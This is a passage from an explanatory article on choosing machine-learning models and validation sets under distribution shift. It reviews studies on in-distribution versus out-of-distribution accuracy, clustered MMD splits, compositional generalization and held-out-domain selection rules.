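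The in-distribution accuracies fell within a narrow range, so the researchers also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The accuracies of these classifiers covered a much wider range. For many of the frozen networks, OOD accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, which suggests that past some point the classifier overfits to the training hospitals.

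They also made the pattern disappear by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten frozen networks together. The points then formed a vertical line, with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, because differences between the frozen networks hid the trend within each one. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same shape for this dataset.

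Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one, a language model assigns abstracts of research papers to 172 subject categories, and the OOD test uses papers from a different period. The checkpoints that were most accurate on the original period were not the most accurate on the other. Another was Waterbirds, but its OOD measure was worst-group accuracy, so that result concerns changed group proportions rather than a new domain.

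These results show that the line can fail on real data, but not that it usually does. The clearest trends on Camelyon17 come from classifiers that a developer following standard practice would not have trained. The results still apply directly to early stopping, because the number of epochs caused much of the trade-off among the standard classifiers. A developer may choose an architecture that improves accuracy in both domains, then lose some of the out-of-distribution gain by training it until in-distribution accuracy peaks.

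### Averages that hide a reversal

In-distribution and OOD accuracy can also be positively correlated across a whole test domain but negatively correlated on most of its examples. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They used one set of models for the search and another to measure the correlation.

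For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth, which served as the new domain. When OOD accuracy was measured on all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, its correlation with in-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

This is possible because accuracy on the remaining images can vary much more between models. Suppose one model scores 62% on the subset and 50% on the rest, while a model with higher in-distribution accuracy scores 60% and 80%. The second model is worse on the subset, which contains 77% of the images, but its overall OOD accuracy is about 65%, compared with 59% for the first.

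The table gives the largest subset reported for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Examples in subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
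| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The search is designed to find subsets with negative correlations, so finding them is not surprising. Two comparisons suggest that chance and general difficulty do not fully explain the result. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. The correlation in the selected subsets also stayed negative when the models used to find them had a different kind of architecture from the models used to measure it, though its strength changed.

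Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on new models but not on new patients. The medical records describe the X-ray subset only loosely. One category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a doctor to predict which patients belong to the subset. A developer cannot use such a subset to select models in advance, because finding it requires labels from the new domain and hundreds or thousands of trained models.

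The finding matters most when a developer needs a model that works well for particular people in the new domain. If only total accuracy at the new hospital matters, and the correlation there is 0.86, in-distribution validation is still a good way to choose a model. However, the chosen model may be worse for most of the patients.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) had already questioned the benchmarks themselves. On theoretical grounds, they favour benchmarks on which the line does not hold. If shortcuts that raise in-distribution accuracy also raise accuracy in the test domain, the benchmark cannot show which models would fail once those shortcuts stop working. The line may then reflect how researchers chose their test domains as much as it reflects the models. It can still be useful to a developer whose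 new domain resembles those in the benchmarks.

### Validation splits built by clustering

Holding out a domain requires records of which domain each example came from, and those records may omit important differences between domains. For example, they may list the hospital that supplied a tissue sample but not how technicians there stained it. Napoli and White instead split the data by its features, so that the training and validation sets differ as much as possible.

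They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average features of the two sets after a transformation called a kernel. Finding the split with the largest MMD turns out to be the same problem as dividing the examples into two compact clusters. If T and V are the training and validation sets, S is their union, and |T| is the number of examples in T, then

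MMD² = |S| / (|T| · |V|) × (spread of S − spread of T − spread of V)

where the spread of a set is the sum of squared distances from its mean. With the set sizes fixed, making the clusters tight pushes their means apart.

Suppose four images have a single feature, valued 0, 1, 9 and 10. Ignoring the kernel, the split {0, 1} and {9, 10} has means of 0.5 and 9.5, so the MMD is 9. The formula gives the same result, since the total spread is 82 and each half has a spread of 0.5, which makes the squared MMD 82 − 1 = 81. The split {0, 9} and {1, 10} has an MMD of only 1 and behaves more like a random split.

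Plain clustering might put all the birds of one class in the validation set. The algorithm therefore requires each class to make up the same share of both sets, and can require the same for each combination of class and domain. It alternates between computing the cluster means and reassigning the examples, using linear programming to satisfy these constraints.

Napoli and White report that this consistently beat other ways of splitting the data across several datasets and training methods, and that test accuracy rose with the MMD between the two sets. The method assumes that the largest differences within the available data resemble the coming shift. If the clusters separate daytime from night-time photographs but the new camera differs in its lens, the split tests how well the model handles a change in lighting rather than a change in lens.

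A clustered split also can't replace a group-balanced one. Suppose the algorithm separated the Waterbirds training images perfectly by background and put a fifth of each class in the validation set, taking images with water first. The validation set would contain 736 landbirds, including all 184 landbirds on water, and 223 waterbirds, none of them on land. The training set would have no landbirds on water left.

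### New combinations of familiar attributes

A new domain can also consist of familiar attributes in unfamiliar combinations. A model might see yellow apples and green bananas in training, then have to recognise a green apple. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of objects labelled with attributes such as shape and colour. For each pair of attributes, they excluded about 10% of the combinations from training and used them for testing.

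They compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint against an oracle that picked the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. In-distribution validation used a tenth of the training data. Out-of-distribution validation used one further combination of attributes held out of training.

| Validation data | Mean loss in test accuracy compared with the oracle |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 9.26 points |
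| One held-out combination | 9.97 points |

Averaged over more than 3,600 models, the two criteria differ by only 0.71 points, and both lose more than 9 points. One combination is probably too narrow a sample, because a checkpoint that handles green apples may still fail on blue bananas. The experiment gives no reason to prefer validating on a single held-out combination, but it does not test a validation set made up of many.

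### A rule tested on datasets that did not shape it

Researchers can overfit a selection rule to benchmarks, just as they can overfit a model to a validation set. Zaveri (2026) avoided this in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* by finalising the rule on two datasets before testing it on two others.

He had begun with a simpler score, which averaged the mean and the minimum accuracy over held-out domains. Compared with pooled in-distribution validation, selecting on that score changed accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS, with a 95% interval from −1.03 to +0.83. On a collection of product reviews the change was −0.34 points, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.05. (Accuracy here means the average over classes.)

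For the second rule, Zaveri trained a network with each of 64 hyperparameter settings on VLCS and Office-Home and looked at all the test results. This led him to a compromise that keeps some of the in-distribution signal:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the best pooled in-distribution accuracy.
2. For each of these, train with each available domain left out in turn and measure accuracy on the missing domain.
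3. Choose the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus its standard deviation across those domains.

He then applied the rule, unchanged, to TerraIncognita and to SVIRO, a set of synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each of the 14 camera locations and car models served once as the new domain.

| Test data | Change from in-distribution selection, in points | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
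| TerraIncognita | +0.444 | 2 and 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 and 7 |
| Both datasets, weighted equally | +0.097 (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960) | 5 and 9 |

If all 14 domains counted equally, the average would be about −0.05, so whether the average is a gain or a loss depends on how the domains are weighted. Results in individual domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. In all 14 cases the rule chose a setting that looked more robust on the available domains, but only five of those settings did better in the new domain.

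On the two datasets used for development, a good overall ranking was not enough to pick the best setting. Mean accuracy on left-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.98 with test accuracy on Office-Home, compared with 0.94 for in-distribution accuracy. On VLCS, in-distribution accuracy had the higher correlation, at 0.81 compared with 0.67. Averaged over both datasets, in-distribution selection was 0.9 points below the best of the 64 settings, and selection by mean accuracy on left-out domains was 2.1 points below it. The best setting beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, so the choice mattered, and in-distribution validation achieved most of the available gain.

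Zaveri does not claim that the two approaches are equivalent, since the interval includes gains and losses of more than half a point. He used one small pretrained network and short training runs. Random variation was also large, and in 11 of the 14 domains the sign of the difference changed between training seeds. Even so, the study is a reason to require evidence in favour of leaving out each of the nine cars in turn, which means training nine networks for every setting and produced no reliable gain.

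Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, report a similarly mixed result for networks that outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. In each of six hyperparameter searches, they selected a setting using data from the training source, then tested the candidates on external datasets. In five searches, another setting did better than the selected one on at least one external dataset.

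That is weaker evidence against in-distribution validation than it sounds, because a setting can be the best overall across several external datasets and still narrowly lose on one. In one polyp search, the selected learning rate had the highest average overlap score over three external datasets, 0.757 out of 1, compared with 0.744 for the next best. On individual datasets it trailed the best learning rate by at most 0.009, less than the 0.013 difference between two runs with the same settings. Kutlusan and Li conclude that the best setting on validation data is not the best for every hospital, but that their searches show no measurable penalty for choosing it.

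### Choosing a validation set for a given problem

The useful question for a developer is what will change in deployment and whether the available data contains examples of that change.

| Validation set | Features that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Few or dissimilar domains; a mild shift; candidates that differ mainly in general quality; no known shortcut | A shortcut that works in every training domain |
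| Held-out domains | Many similar domains, such as cameras; enough data to spare some; new domains of the same kind expected | Held-out domains that do not resemble the next one |
| Group-balanced | A known shortcut; examples of every important group; uncertain proportions in deployment | A change that the named groups do not cover |

A developer can also combine held-out domains with group balancing. Suppose a developer has data from 50 hospitals and knows that a classifier may rely on chest drains. They could hold out ten hospitals and, within those ten, give equal weight to patients with and without a drain in each class. The score would then test for both the known shortcut and unfamiliar equipment. With only three hospitals, holding one out would remove a third of the variety from training and leave a single hospital to represent all future ones. Balancing the known groups across all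 three would probably be better.

If the new domain is already accessible, labelling some of its examples may help more than refining any of these proxies. Oracle selection improved ERM by 5.5 points on TerraIncognita, a wildlife camera dataset, but by less than 1.5 points on each of the other five datasets, excluding Coloured MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue, about their own benchmarks, that the easiest way to build a classifier for cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.
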